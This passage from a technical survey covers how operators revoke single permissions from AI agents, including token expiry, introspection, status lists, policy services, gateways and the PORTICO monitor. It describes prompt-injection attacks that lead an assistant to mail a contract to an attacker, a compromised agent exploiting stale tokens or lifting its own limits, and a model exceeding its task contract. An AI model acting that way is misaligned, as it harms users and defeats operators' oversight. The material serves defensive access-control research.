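Under this policy, a token lasts 30 seconds and allows one message. The last line makes the engine reject a recipient whose address comes only from untrusted material, such as the malicious email. To withdraw permission to send, the company would remove this block. The engine would then stop issuing tokens for sending, and any unused token would expire within 30 seconds.

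Capabilities can still depend on each other. Since `send_mail` requires `read_mail`, withdrawing `read_mail` also stops the assistant from sending once it has no valid token for reading. That may be sensible, but the operator should know about it first. AGENTCAP includes an analyser that checks a policy for such problems before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could ever use `delete_customer`, because the rules required a combination that another rule prohibited.

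The trust score can also cause over-revocation. Every refusal counts as suspicious and, by default, reduces the score by 30%. Suppose the company removes `send_mail` while the assistant has the default starting score of 0.8, and the assistant keeps trying to send. Its score falls to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, it loses all write permissions after the second refusal, including those for code changes and invoice payments. After the third, the system revokes everything and isolates it. If paying invoices requires a score of 0.8, a single refusal stops payments. Each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the assistant would need 79 of them to recover from 0.56 to 0.8. A company that withdraws a capability on purpose should not count the resulting refusals against the agent.

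In the reported tests, the additional checks took little time. Over 10,000 runs, the median was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. With GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded 33.23% of the time without AGENTCAP and never with it. On tasks without attacks, AGENTCAP lowered the completion rate by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and by 3.1 with GPT-4o. The policies stayed fixed throughout the benchmarks, so these results support using narrow permissions but do not measure what happens when an operator withdraws one.

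### Tokens for one declared action

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) describes tokens that each authorize a single call. Before acting, the agent declares the tool, inputs and target. The issuer puts this declaration into a standard form, calculates a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the declaration changes) and includes the hash in a token that should last only seconds. The service recalculates the hash from the actual request and refuses the request if the two differ. An agent therefore can't use a token issued for sending Maria's colleague a meeting time to send a contract to someone else.

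Each transaction token comes from a longer-lived root token, which limits what the agent may do. Revoking a transaction token stops one action, and revoking the root token stops all of them. To remove only the ability to send mail, the company would change the policy that the issuer consults, revoke the old root token and issue a new one without that permission. The company still needs a record of the agent's capabilities, even if each token is bound to a single action.

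The method also doesn't ensure that the declared action is a good one. If the malicious email persuades the assistant before it declares an action, the assistant will declare that it wants to send the contract to the attacker, and the token will match the request. Coetzee leaves that judgement to the company's policy. The issuer and the service must also put declarations into exactly the same form. Coetzee ranks a mismatch between them as the most likely serious risk, since it could let requests bypass authorization altogether.

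### A request to revoke selected scopes

The designs so far let an operator record a single permission but provide no standard message for withdrawing it. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, April 2026) proposes one. It lists partial revocation among the features RFC 7009 lacks and defines a new endpoint, `/agent/revoke`, which takes an agent's identifier instead of a token. A request can list scopes to remove in `revoke_scopes` and scopes to keep in `retain_scopes`. It can also suspend access for a set number of seconds.

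The IT department's request might be:

```
{
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:office-assistant",
  "reason": {
    "code": "SECURITY_INCIDENT",
    "description": "Sent a contract to an outside address"
  },
  "cascade_depth": 0,
  "revoke_scopes": ["mail.send"]
}
```

The zero limits the request to this agent, excluding any agents it has delegated to. The result is still unclear, because another field, `revoke_all_tokens`, is true unless the sender sets it to false. One server might cancel all of the assistant's tokens and leave it without access. Another might cancel them, remove `mail.send` from the grant and let the assistant get new tokens with the other four scopes. A third might treat the list as an exception to the default. Chen and Su do not specify which is correct, and their only example request revokes everything and uses neither scope list.

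Setting `revoke_all_tokens` to false also doesn't specify what happens to a signed token that the assistant already has. The server can't edit that token, so it must either cancel it or let it continue to allow sending. A request that lists both permissions to revoke and permissions to retain may also leave some out. If the IT department revokes `mail.send` and retains `calendar.read`, the server has no instruction about `repo.write`.

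The request also has no field for a user or a grant. If all two thousand employees use an assistant with the same `agent_id`, the company could use the request to turn off mail sending for all of them without asking each person for a new approval. It could not use the request to turn off mail sending for Maria alone unless her assistant had its own identifier.

The example reply includes the number of agents and tokens revoked, a list of the affected agents and a reference to the audit log, whereas RFC 7009 provides only a status code. The reply does not show which scopes the server removed or which remain, so after a partial revocation the company would have to check the grant some other way.

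The security section contains only "TBD". It should at least explain who may remove permissions from whose agents. The proposal expired on October 29, 2026, and no revision appears to have replaced it. Meiling Chen is also the first author of the August 2026 analysis with the picnic example, which still lists revocation by task as a gap and deliberately proposes no solution. A related draft, *Policy, Lifecycle, and Intent Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests* (Chen and Su, 2026), would tie an authorization's lifetime to an outside process. That could end permissions when a task finishes, but an operator would still need a request for removing one permission early.

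### What finer units cost

Dividing permissions into smaller units gives users more decisions to make. Chen and colleagues describe a home with hundreds of devices, where a separate scope for each function could produce a list of thousands for the owner to approve, which few people would read. A company can group the entries on screen, for example under "read and send your mail", and still store them separately. But RFC 9396 requires the server to show the user everything the client requests, so the grouping can't hide a permission.

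Recording permissions separately also requires larger tokens or more of them. Cruz notes that many web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes in the part of a request that carries the token, and recommends a warning at 4 kilobytes. If a token would have more than ten entries, he advises using one that the service looks up, or a link to a list of permissions stored elsewhere. Either option makes the service depend on information stored outside the token. Using a separate token for each capability keeps each token small, but gives the company more tokens to issue, renew and track.

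Very narrow permissions can stop legitimate work. *Rego Policy in OAuth* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, describes how broad scopes give agents too much power, while narrow ones cause frequent refusals that interrupt their tasks. The AGENTCAP experiments offer some evidence of the second problem. In Progent, an earlier system, a model wrote the rules for each task and often limited inputs to values it expected. With GPT-4o, agents using Progent completed 68.04% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.35% for AGENTCAP. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the difference to legitimate calls that Progent refused because its rules didn't cover their inputs.

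Detailed policies are also harder for people to check. With eight capabilities, the AGENTCAP analyser had to examine 28 pairs, and with eleven, 55. Limits, prerequisites and exceptions add to the work. The *Rego Policy in OAuth* proposal would put rules written in a programming language into authorization details. Such rules could express almost any limit, but an administrator might have to understand a program to remove one permission safely.

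For Maria's assistant, the best unit of permission is probably one action on one resource. This separates sending from reading, and an administrator can understand a list of five entries. The permission to pay invoices should also limit the amount, because the company may want to reduce the assistant's spending without stopping payments entirely. Separate permissions for every recipient or message would create more work and give the IT department little more control.

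Changing the units later is slow. A company that has only the scope `mail` must define separate permissions for reading and sending, update the mail service to enforce them, and decide what existing grants for `mail` now allow. If it starts this work only after the assistant has sent the contract, it will probably have to revoke all access to mail until the work is done.

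## Making a withdrawal take effect at the next request

Suppose the IT department marks the permission to send mail as withdrawn in Maria's grant. If the mail service checks only the token the assistant already holds, it will still send the assistant's mail. The withdrawal has no effect until the service receives a newer token or gets current information from somewhere else.

The *stale window* is the time between the withdrawal and the moment the last service stops accepting the permission. A company can shorten it in several ways, but some of them can't withdraw one permission while keeping the others active.

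### Waiting for the token to expire

The simplest method is to issue short-lived tokens. The assistant's old token soon expires, and its replacement omits `mail.send`. The other four permissions stay active throughout. This adds no work to individual calls, because the mail service still checks only the token.

The number of calls that a service may honour after the withdrawal is at most:

```
call rate × (remaining token life + notification delay)
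```

The notification delay is the time the withdrawal takes to reach the server that issues tokens. It adds to the token's life because the server might issue a new token with all five scopes just before the change arrives. If the assistant makes 5 calls a second, tokens last 300 seconds and the delay is 2 seconds, the assistant can make at most 5 × 302, or 1,510, calls after the withdrawal. In the worst case, every call sends a message, and a single message was enough to leak the contract. If the mail service also allows clocks to differ by two minutes, it may accept the expired token for two more minutes, which adds 600 calls.

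Some products rely on token expiry even in emergencies. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a permanent "kill switch" for agents that blocks new delegations, but the agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire, so the page recommends short lifetimes.

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. Two thousand assistants with 300-second tokens need about 7 renewals a second. With 30-second tokens they need about 67, and the limit falls from 1,510 calls to 160. The assistants also depend more on the authorization server. During an outage, each one keeps every permission in its current token until the token expires, then loses them all because it cannot renew.

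Expiry also limits only the agent's direct use of the token. An agent may have used the token to start a job that never checks it again, and that job can continue after the token expires. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), short-lived credentials are effective when every use goes through the issuer and the time limit also covers derived credentials and operations that a service has already accepted.

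### Looking the token up on every call

With introspection, the mail service asks the authorization server about the token before it acts. After the withdrawal, the reply for the assistant's token could be:

```
{
  "active": true,
  "sub": "maria",
  "client_id": "office-assistant",
  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

The token still lists five scopes, but the server has left four out of its response: `mail.send` because the company withdrew it, and three others because they are unrelated to mail. The service can therefore refuse to send mail and still let the assistant read it. Richer allows a server to return only some of a token's scopes to a given service, although his reason is to keep services from learning more about the network than they need.

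This also works for signed tokens that a service could check by itself, as long as the service uses the scopes in the reply instead of those in the token. The reply's `scope` field is optional. If it is missing and the service falls back on the token's list, the assistant can send again.

The standard does not guarantee that the server derives the scopes from the current grant. Richer's list of required checks includes whether the token has expired or been revoked, but not whether a single scope has been withdrawn. A server could pass every check on the list and still return the original five scopes. The company can test this by withdrawing a scope and then looking up a token it issued earlier.

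Each lookup adds a network request to the call and increases the load on the authorization server. Richer gives no timings, but a request to another machine usually takes much longer than checking a token locally.

A service can make fewer lookups by caching replies, though never beyond the token's expiry time. If the mail service keeps each reply for one second, an assistant that makes 5 calls a second causes one lookup instead of five. With the same 2-second notification delay, caching lengthens the stale window from 2 seconds (10 calls) to 3 seconds (15 calls). For most uses, avoiding four out of five lookups is probably worth five more calls in the stale window, but Richer notes that highly sensitive environments can turn caching off.

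He sets no rule for what a service should do if the authorization server does not answer. Legant, a system that issues and checks tokens for agents, offers a strict mode that queries its database on every call and rejects the call if the query fails or the database has no record of the token.

### Publishing a list of token statuses

A service can avoid looking up each token separately by downloading the status of many tokens at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a signed file for this purpose. Each token contains the file's address and a position in the file. The service reads the value at that position, where 0 means valid, 1 means invalid and 2 means suspended. With one bit per token, a list of a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. The specification is in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a standard.

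A status list gives each token exactly one status, which applies to the whole token. Looker and colleagues left out support for multiple statuses to keep the format simple. If the company marks the assistant's token as invalid, all five permissions stop. The company can use the list to withdraw a single capability only if it issues a separate token for each one.

The format reserves five values for private use, so a company could assign one to each of the assistant's scopes, with 3 meaning "valid except for sending mail". That would leave no value for an assistant that had lost two scopes, and every service would have to know the private codes. Looker and colleagues also warn that any status beyond valid and invalid can reveal information to outsiders who read the list.

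Once a service has the list, it can make each check without a network request, but it may take longer to learn of a withdrawal. The list can include a `ttl` value, which indicates how long to wait before looking for a new version. Suppose the company publishes a list every 60 seconds with a `ttl` of 60. A service that downloads a list just before its replacement appears will keep using the old one for another minute. With the 2-second notification delay, the service could miss a withdrawal for 122 seconds and honour 610 calls. If it counts the 60 seconds from when the company issued the list, which Looker and colleagues suggest for critical uses, the maximum is 310 calls.

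The list can also have an expiry time, after which services must not rely on it. A service that cannot obtain a valid list should reject the token. During an outage, a service can therefore keep checking tokens against its copy of the list until that copy expires, and should then reject every token on the list.

Legant has a looser mode that publishes a signed list of revoked tokens. Its server may cache the list for 5 seconds, and services in the documentation's example fetch it every 10 seconds, so a withdrawal could take about 15 seconds to reach them. If a service can't fetch a new list, by default it keeps accepting tokens until they expire. An operator can instead have the service reject tokens once its list is older than a set limit, such as 30 seconds. The default keeps agents working through an outage, but it also lets anyone who can block the list keep a revoked token usable until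 it expires.

### Asking a policy decision service

A *policy decision service* holds the company's current rules and decides whether to allow a request. The mail service sends it the request's details before acting and gets back a yes or no. South recommends that services leave authorization decisions to a dedicated server so that the company can manage its rules in one place.

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a standard format for these questions and answers. People often call it AuthZEN, after the working group that wrote it. It became a final specification in January 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). When the assistant tries to send a message, the mail service could ask:

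```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "maria" },
  "action":   { "name": "send" },
  "resource": { "type": "mailbox", "id": "maria" },
  "context":  { "agent": "office-assistant" }
}
```

The reply is `{ "decision": false }`, so the mail service must refuse the request. A request to read the same mailbox specifies a different action and is still allowed. The company can therefore withdraw one capability by changing one rule, without editing or replacing any token. The mail service can also include the recipient in its question, so a rule could refuse only messages to outside addresses.

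The assistant acts for Maria, so she is the subject of the authorization request, and a rule against all sending by her could block her own mail program. A rule that names only `office-assistant` would miss the drafting agent. The safest rule blocks sending whenever any agent acts for Maria, which covers the drafting agent without anyone having to find its token. This works only if the mail service includes the agent's identity in the request's `context` field, which AuthZEN makes optional.

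Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, adapt the format to agents' tool calls. An MCP server, or a gateway in front of it, requests a decision on the tool and its inputs before the tool runs. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, a call to `get_customer` becomes a check on whether Alice may get one particular customer's record, with the agent's identity and a case number as context. Olivier argues that scopes cannot determine whether a specific call with specific inputs is allowed. The profile is still a draft, which the working group adopted in June 2026 (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards*, a blog post by a company that sells policy software, points out that a refusal comes back as a protocol error, so the tool can't run even if the client ignores the refusal.

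Each decision normally takes one request. Gazitt and colleagues include a response time of 60 milliseconds in an example reply, but only to illustrate the format. A service can also request several decisions at once. If replying to a message requires both reading and sending, for example, the service can combine the two checks and have the decision service stop at the first refusal. An optional search function lists the actions a user may take on a resource. The IT department could use it to confirm that the assistant can still read Maria's mailbox.

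If one question in a group causes an error, its answer defaults to a refusal. An error that affects the whole request, such as a server failure, is not a decision, and the specification lets the service choose what to do next. As with introspection, a service that reuses earlier answers makes fewer requests but has a longer stale window.

### Blocking a tool at a gateway

A company that cannot change the mail service can put a gateway between the agent and its tools. Because MCP requests now have the tool's name in a header, the gateway can block `send_mail` and pass everything else through.

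Civic's *Revocation and Kill Switch* describes a commercial gateway that works this way. In one example, an operator stops an agent from deleting calendar events but still lets it read and create them. The operator can also restrict a tool's inputs, disconnect a whole server or remove all of the agent's connections. Civic accepts these commands only through a chat interface that the agent cannot call, because a compromised agent might otherwise lift its own restrictions.

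To block a tool by name, the gateway only has to check the name against a list that it can store locally. Civic describes the effect as instant but gives no timings. If the gateway fails, calls that depend on it fail too.

The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Civic warns that a block does not revoke the OAuth grant at the mail provider or stop what the agent does on its own computer. An agent with a token that the mail provider accepts directly can bypass the gateway, so it is safer for the gateway to keep that token and never share it with the agent. The operator also has to block every tool that can send mail, including any that forwards or replies to messages.

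A larger company may have many gateways, each with its own copy of the rules. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when some gateways miss a withdrawal. They set up eight gateways and two relays, each of which passed withdrawals to four gateways. Both relays confirmed that they had received and stored the withdrawal, but the researchers blocked the connection between the second relay and its gateways. Those four gateways then allowed 112 of the 225 test calls, and every allowed call changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. The proportion follows from how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

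Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, on ten tasks with two repetitions. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's further calls. When it did not, the agent made 344 more calls and caused 145 changes. These tests withdrew access by ending a whole session, but a block on a single tool could also fail to reach the gateways. Because the relay's confirmation looks the same whether or not the gateways have applied the change, Liu and colleagues count a withdrawal as complete only when every gateway has confirmed enforcement and a set observation period has passed without a forbidden change.

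### Limiting the number of uses

A token can also expire after a fixed number of calls. Parakhin (2026) argues in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that this suits agents better than a time limit, because a faster agent uses up its token sooner instead of making more calls. If each token allows 20 calls, the assistant can make at most 20 after the authorization server stops issuing tokens with `mail.send`. It could make another 10 during the 2-second notification delay, for a total of 30.

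The table compares this with the other methods, at 5 calls a second and with the same delay.

| Method | Longest stale window | Calls honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Token that lasts 300 seconds | 302 seconds | 1,510 |
| Status list published every 60 seconds and kept for 60 | 122 seconds | 610 |
| Token with 20 uses | 6 seconds | 30 |
| Lookup with a one-second cache | 3 seconds | 15 |
| Lookup on every call | 2 seconds | 10 |

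Parakhin simulated a much faster agent, making 100 calls per time step. After a withdrawal, it made 6,000 calls when its token lasted 60 steps, but 50 when its token was limited to 50 uses. These figures match his formulas exactly because the simulated agent worked at a constant speed. The simulation checks the arithmetic but doesn't measure a real service.

Limiting the number of times a token can be used helps much less with slow agents. In a second simulation, ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting at each step. On average, they made 29.9 unauthorized calls with time-limited tokens and 32.3 with tokens limited to 60 uses. If Maria's assistant sent one message a minute, a 300-second token would allow about five messages after a withdrawal, while a token with 20 uses would allow 20 messages over 20 minutes. A token should therefore have both limits and expire when it reaches either one.

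The overhead depends on how often the agent needs a new token. By Parakhin's formula, 2% of calls require a renewal if the limit is 50 uses, 5% if it is 20, and 10% if it is 10. As with expiry, the new token can leave out a single scope, so the agent keeps its other permissions.

Something also has to count the uses, and it should not be the agent. If three copies of the mail service keep separate counts, a token with 20 uses could allow 60. Zhou and Zhang explain that a shared limit requires a common record of which operations have reserved or used part of that limit. The mail service would have to reserve a use in that record before sending, which brings back a lookup on every call. If the record is unavailable, the service cannot check how many uses remain.

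A use limit also doesn't make the remaining calls less harmful. Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could save its last calls for the most damaging actions. For sending confidential documents or paying invoices, even 20 calls may be too many, so a fresh check before each call is worth the delay.

### When the check is unavailable

A service that cannot get a current answer must either refuse the request (*failing closed*) or allow it based on older information (*failing open*). Suppose the authorization server is down for ten minutes. If all of the assistant's services fail closed, the assistant loses all five permissions during the outage, although the company withdrew only one. If the mail service fails open, the assistant could make up to 3,000 calls at 5 a second, and an attacker would have a reason to cause the outage.

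Liu and colleagues do not recommend one choice for every application, and the company can choose separately for each capability. Sending mail and paying invoices should fail closed, because one wrong call can do lasting damage. Reading the calendar could continue on the last known answer for a few minutes, since Maria would probably rather her assistant still knew about her next meeting.

Services should also treat old refusals differently from old approvals. If the mail service has already received notice that the company withdrew `mail.send`, it should keep refusing `mail.send` requests throughout the outage, even if it normally fails open. It must also reject outdated lists that would undo the withdrawal. Legant numbers each new version of its list higher than the last, and its software rejects any list numbered lower than the one it has.

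If the mail service reports an outage as a missing permission, the assistant may ask Maria to approve `mail.send` again, and she may agree without knowing why the permission disappeared. If the service instead returns a temporary error, such as HTTP status 503, the agent's software can try again later and the grant stays unchanged.

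## Withdrawing a capability in the middle of a task

An agent often needs a permission for only one step of a long task. If it keeps the permission until the task ends, an attacker who reaches the agent later can still use it. Revoking the permission between steps is much easier if the agent can reach the resource only through an intermediary that someone else can switch off. The idea of using such an intermediary comes from operating systems research of the 1970s.

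### Revocable intermediaries

*Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) examines systems in which programs hold *object-capabilities*, unforgeable references that both identify an object, such as a file, and carry privileges for using it, such as reading and writing. Programs can copy these references and pass them on, which makes sharing easy but revocation hard. If program A gives program B a reference that allows reading and writing, and later tries to reduce B's access by sending a reference with fewer privileges, B can keep both and still read and write.

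Redell considers several remedies. A could search B's memory and weaken every copy, but B might move the copies during the search or might already have passed some to other programs. The file's owner could change the file's identifier, but that would invalidate everyone's references. A could also put a *caretaker* between B and the file, a small program that holds the real reference and carries out B's requests. A can replace the caretaker's reference with a weaker one at any time, but every access requires an extra call, and B has to deal with a program instead of a file.

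It is more convenient for the operating system to act as the caretaker. A stores its reference to the file in a small *link* and gives B a reference to the link. When B uses it, the system follows the link to the file without letting B copy the reference inside. B gets only the privileges that appear at every step. If A deletes the write privilege from the link, B can no longer write but can still read. A doesn't have to find B's copies of the reference to the link, because they all lead through the same link.

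Redell wanted revocation to take effect immediately and to work on each privilege separately, which is the granularity Maria's IT department needs. His final design builds the links into the base of the operating system, partly because following a chain of separate links could be slow. Whoever grants access must still decide beforehand whether to make the reference revocable, and Redell recommends doing so whenever there is any doubt about the recipient. Revocation can't undo what a program has already done with its access.

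One of Redell's applications resembles a task with several steps. A program that calls another can mark each reference it passes as temporary or lasting. The system automatically revokes the temporary ones as soon as the called program finishes.

Many researchers believed that object-capabilities could not be revoked. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this the "Irrevocability Myth" and answers it with a simple construction. Alice wants to give Bob access to a resource called Carol. She creates two connected objects, F and R, gives F to Bob and keeps R. Bob's messages go to F, through R and on to Carol. When Alice tells R to stop forwarding, Bob still has F but can no longer use it to reach Carol. If Bob has given F to Ted, Ted loses access too.

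Miller and colleagues trace the myth that capabilities can't be revoked partly to the habit of describing object-capabilities as keys. If Alice gives Bob a copy of her key, she can't take it back or find the copies he has made. But Alice can instead give Bob a forwarder, which passes his requests to Carol until Alice disables it, so Bob never has direct access to Carol.

A signed access token is more like a key, and a gateway that holds the mail provider's token without passing it on is more like a forwarder. But the forwarder that Miller and colleagues describe is either on or off. To stop Maria's assistant from sending mail while still letting it read mail, the company would need either a separate forwarder for each permission or, as in Redell's design, an intermediary that can drop one privilege and keep another.

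### PORTICO

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents. "Lingering authority" is a temporary permission that stays available after the reason for it has ended. PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools, removes such permissions. Because the model may have read malicious text, PORTICO treats everything the model writes as a request to check.

The monitor works from a *task contract*, which people write before the task starts. The contract lists what the agent may do from the beginning, what it may request later, what ends each later permission and what is always forbidden. Simplified, part of one contract is:

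```
at the start:  read and write src/api.py
               read and write tests/test_api.py
on request:    read and write src/serialization.py
               read tests/test_serialization.py
until:         tests pass, subgoal complete or phase over
never:         read notes/packaging.md
               write requirements.txt
               use the network
```

To apply the contract, the monitor must identify what each call would do. It can't rely on the tool's name, because a single shell tool can read a file, delete it or send it across the network. A *typed catalogue* therefore maps each call to a tool, a privilege, a resource and a kind of effect, along with the purpose and phase of the task. For a shell command, the monitor checks for file names, network destinations, and changes to software packages or the code's version history. If it can't classify a command, it blocks the command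 or requires explicit approval.

An agent gets an additional permission in three steps:

1. **Request.** The agent asks for access to a resource. This doesn't read or change anything.
2. **Grant.** If a rule in the contract matches, the monitor creates *handles*, which are opaque identifiers such as `g0001:r1`. Each handle stands for certain effects on one resource, and the agent sees it on its next turn.
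3. **Invoke.** The agent calls a tool with the handle, and the monitor checks the handle before the tool runs.

Santos-Grueiro calls the permission issued in step 2 a "grant". Unlike the stored record of what Maria has allowed, it lasts for part of one task, so *temporary grant* is a clearer name here. Each handle works only during the period of its own temporary grant, called an *epoch*. If the agent later regains access to the same file, it receives a new handle, and the old one remains invalid.

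The monitor allows a call only if it passes this test:

```
no permanent ban applies
AND the task is in the right phase
AND (the permission was in the starting set
     OR the handle belongs to an open temporary grant
        that covers this call)
```

A temporary grant ends with a *closure event*, which must come from a source the monitor trusts. The event can be passing tests that the monitor ran itself, a report from the workflow software that a subgoal or phase is over, or a direct revocation by an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has finished a subgoal, the monitor only logs the statement. The model's statements can't restore access either, because reopening it requires a new trusted event, such as human approval or the start of another phase.

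Maria's IT department could use an authenticated revocation to stop an assistant from sending mail halfway through a task, but only if the contract made sending available on request. The revocation closes a temporary grant and returns the agent to its starting set of permissions. If the company had put `mail.send` in that set for convenience, the assistant could still send mail after the revocation.

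### From request to rejected reuse

Santos-Grueiro's main example is a small programming task. The agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`.

1. At the start, the agent can use the API file and its test file, and can run the API tests.
2. It tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. The monitor refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to the serialization file. The monitor finds a matching rule and issues handles for the next turn.
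4. It reads the file with one handle and edits it with another.
5. The tests pass. The monitor closes the temporary grant and removes both handles.
6. The agent tries one of the old handles again. The monitor refuses before the file changes.

The agent can still edit the API file after step 5. It may also remember the name of the serialization file and what it read there, since closure changes the agent's permissions, not its memory. But it can't use the name to access the file without a working handle.

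In a second example, an agent repairing a renderer gets temporary permission to read a note. After the inspection, it loses access to the note but keeps access to the source code and tests, so it can continue the repair.

The intended guarantee is that a permission that depends on a closed grant is gone by the agent's next turn. In Santos-Grueiro's notation, V_t is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn t, and c is the first turn after the monitor processes the closure event. A permission α from that grant must then satisfy:

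```
α ∉ V_t   for every t ≥ c
```

The agent begins with only the starting set. Before each later call, the monitor processes any waiting closure events and recalculates V_t from the starting set and the grants still open. Nothing else can add a permission, so a removed permission can return only through a new grant with a new handle.

This holds only if every call goes through the monitor and the catalogue classifies each call correctly. The monitor must also process calls one at a time or recheck each handle just before the tool acts. Otherwise, a call it permitted before closure could still take effect afterwards.

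### Testing the same agent without revocation

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of the system that never revokes anything. It starts with the same permissions and issues the same temporary grants at the same turns. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model.

In each of ten runs, the agent used a temporary permission and then tried to read the same resource again after closure. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while the version without revocation allowed all of them. Both versions completed every task and made the same decisions before closure.

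Rereading a file may be harmless, so another test used writing. In each of six fixed sequences of calls, none chosen by a model, the agent received permission to write, used it once and tried the old handle again after closure. PORTICO carried out none of the six forbidden writes, and the other version carried out all six.

Six further cases did involve the live Qwen3 model: two each for file writes, changes to the code's version history or settings, and sending data over the network to simulated hosts. In each case, the model used its handle once for a legitimate purpose and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. The malicious reuse again succeeded in 0 of 6 cases with PORTICO and 6 of 6 without revocation. All six legitimate uses succeeded in both conditions.

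These samples are small, but more importantly, the results follow almost directly from the rules, because a system will accept an old handle again unless it has correctly cancelled it. The tests are good evidence that the implementation does what its design requires. They don't measure how often agents try to reuse old permissions in ordinary work, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present them as estimates of how often attacks succeed.

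Three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, each attempted three tasks with temporary grants. With PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude completed all three tasks and Gemini completed one. The results were identical without revocation, and no model did anything forbidden with or without it. With full access, all three models completed every task, but GPT-5.5 exceeded the contract in two of its three runs. The PORTICO runs show that other models can work with the request procedure. They provide little evidence about the benefit of revocation, because there were only nine runs per condition and no violations occurred even without it.

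### What closure costs

The wider study compared PORTICO with ordinary ways of restricting a coding agent. It used 68 artificial tasks in three groups, and the Qwen3 model attempted each task five times under each condition. The table gives the results as percentages of runs.

| Result | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO, starting permissions only | PORTICO with temporary grants |
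|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effects, with tempting resources in reach | 100 | 82 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed, where many tasks needed extra access | 97 | 97 | 97 | 21 | 87 |
| Completed, with misleading material nearby | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Stayed within the contract, same tasks as the row above | 69 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because PORTICO enforced the same contract that the researcher used to score the runs, while the allowlist and the sandbox had no access to it. The separate tests of writing after closure avoided this problem by using scoring files that the monitor never read.

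The second row is more informative. An agent limited to its starting permissions was safe but finished only about a fifth of the tasks. Temporary grants raised completion to 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the allowlist. Some of the remaining failures happened because the contract allowed too little access or gave the agent no way to request what it needed.

Santos-Grueiro also tried PORTICO on eight real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. In one run, the agent edited Flask's session code and got temporary permission to read `src/flask/app.py`. It then tried to open a packaging file, and the monitor refused. The Qwen3 model completed all 14 tasks without a violation, but it also did so under the five other conditions, including full access. The system therefore works on real project layouts, though in this test it prevented no violations that would otherwise have happened.

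Additional runs on these projects showed more clearly how revocation can keep an agent from finishing a task. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. In some cases, the monitor revoked a permission before the agent had finished with it, and the contract had no trusted way to restore it. In others, the agent didn't request the permission again. Passing tests are a convenient sign that a step is over, but programmers often return to a file afterward.

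A better contract could recover some of those tasks, perhaps by dividing the work into more phases or letting a person approve renewed access. But someone has to write the contract, and the monitor enforces any mistakes in it. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the forbidden packaging note to the list of permitted requests, PORTICO let the agent read the note. When the serialization file was moved into the starting set, there was no longer a temporary grant to revoke at closure.

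Eight templates covered the contracts for all 70 tasks in one collection, so companies may not need to write every contract from scratch. The study did not measure how long contracts take to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one. It also did not test databases, browsers or online services such as Maria's mailbox. Santos-Grueiro offers the monitor as an MCP server that other coding agents can use.

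### Hiding a tool or refusing it

After a withdrawal, the software around the model can stop offering the tool, or it can leave the tool visible and refuse any call to it. PORTICO removes expired handles from the list the model sees, and its monitor rejects them if the model tries to use them anyway.

Security comes from refusing calls to the revoked tool. If the software only hid `send_mail`, the assistant could still call it by the name that appeared in an earlier turn, and the mail service would send the message. Hiding the tool as well may help, because a model may waste time on options it can see but can't use, or plan its work around them.

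Hiding unavailable options from an agent may reduce pointless attempts on some tasks, but the evidence is mixed and doesn't establish a general benefit. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that enforced the same rules but kept a broad list of possible actions in view. Over 20 runs of four tasks, neither version let a forbidden action through. The monitor blocked 67 attempts under PORTICO and 84 with the broad list. Both versions completed only 5 of the 20 runs, and the whole difference in blocked attempts came from the runs that failed. In a separate set of eight tasks, the result reversed, with 48 blocked attempts under PORTICO and 39 when everything stayed visible.

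A broad list is more dangerous when the checks are less precise. A third version showed the model everything and used coarser rules. It finished all 20 runs and blocked only 25 attempts, but it carried out ten forbidden actions.

Other researchers hide tools for reliability as well as safety. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), software uses a record of the information each tool needs and produces to find the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal. It then shows the model only the tools needed for the next step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) builds on this method by also considering each tool's risk. It treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority, so a high-risk tool should appear only when the task needs it and the agent is authorized to use it. Santos-Grueiro points out that such filters hide whole tools. They can remove `write_file`, whereas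 PORTICO handles make it possible to withdraw write access to one file and keep it for the others.

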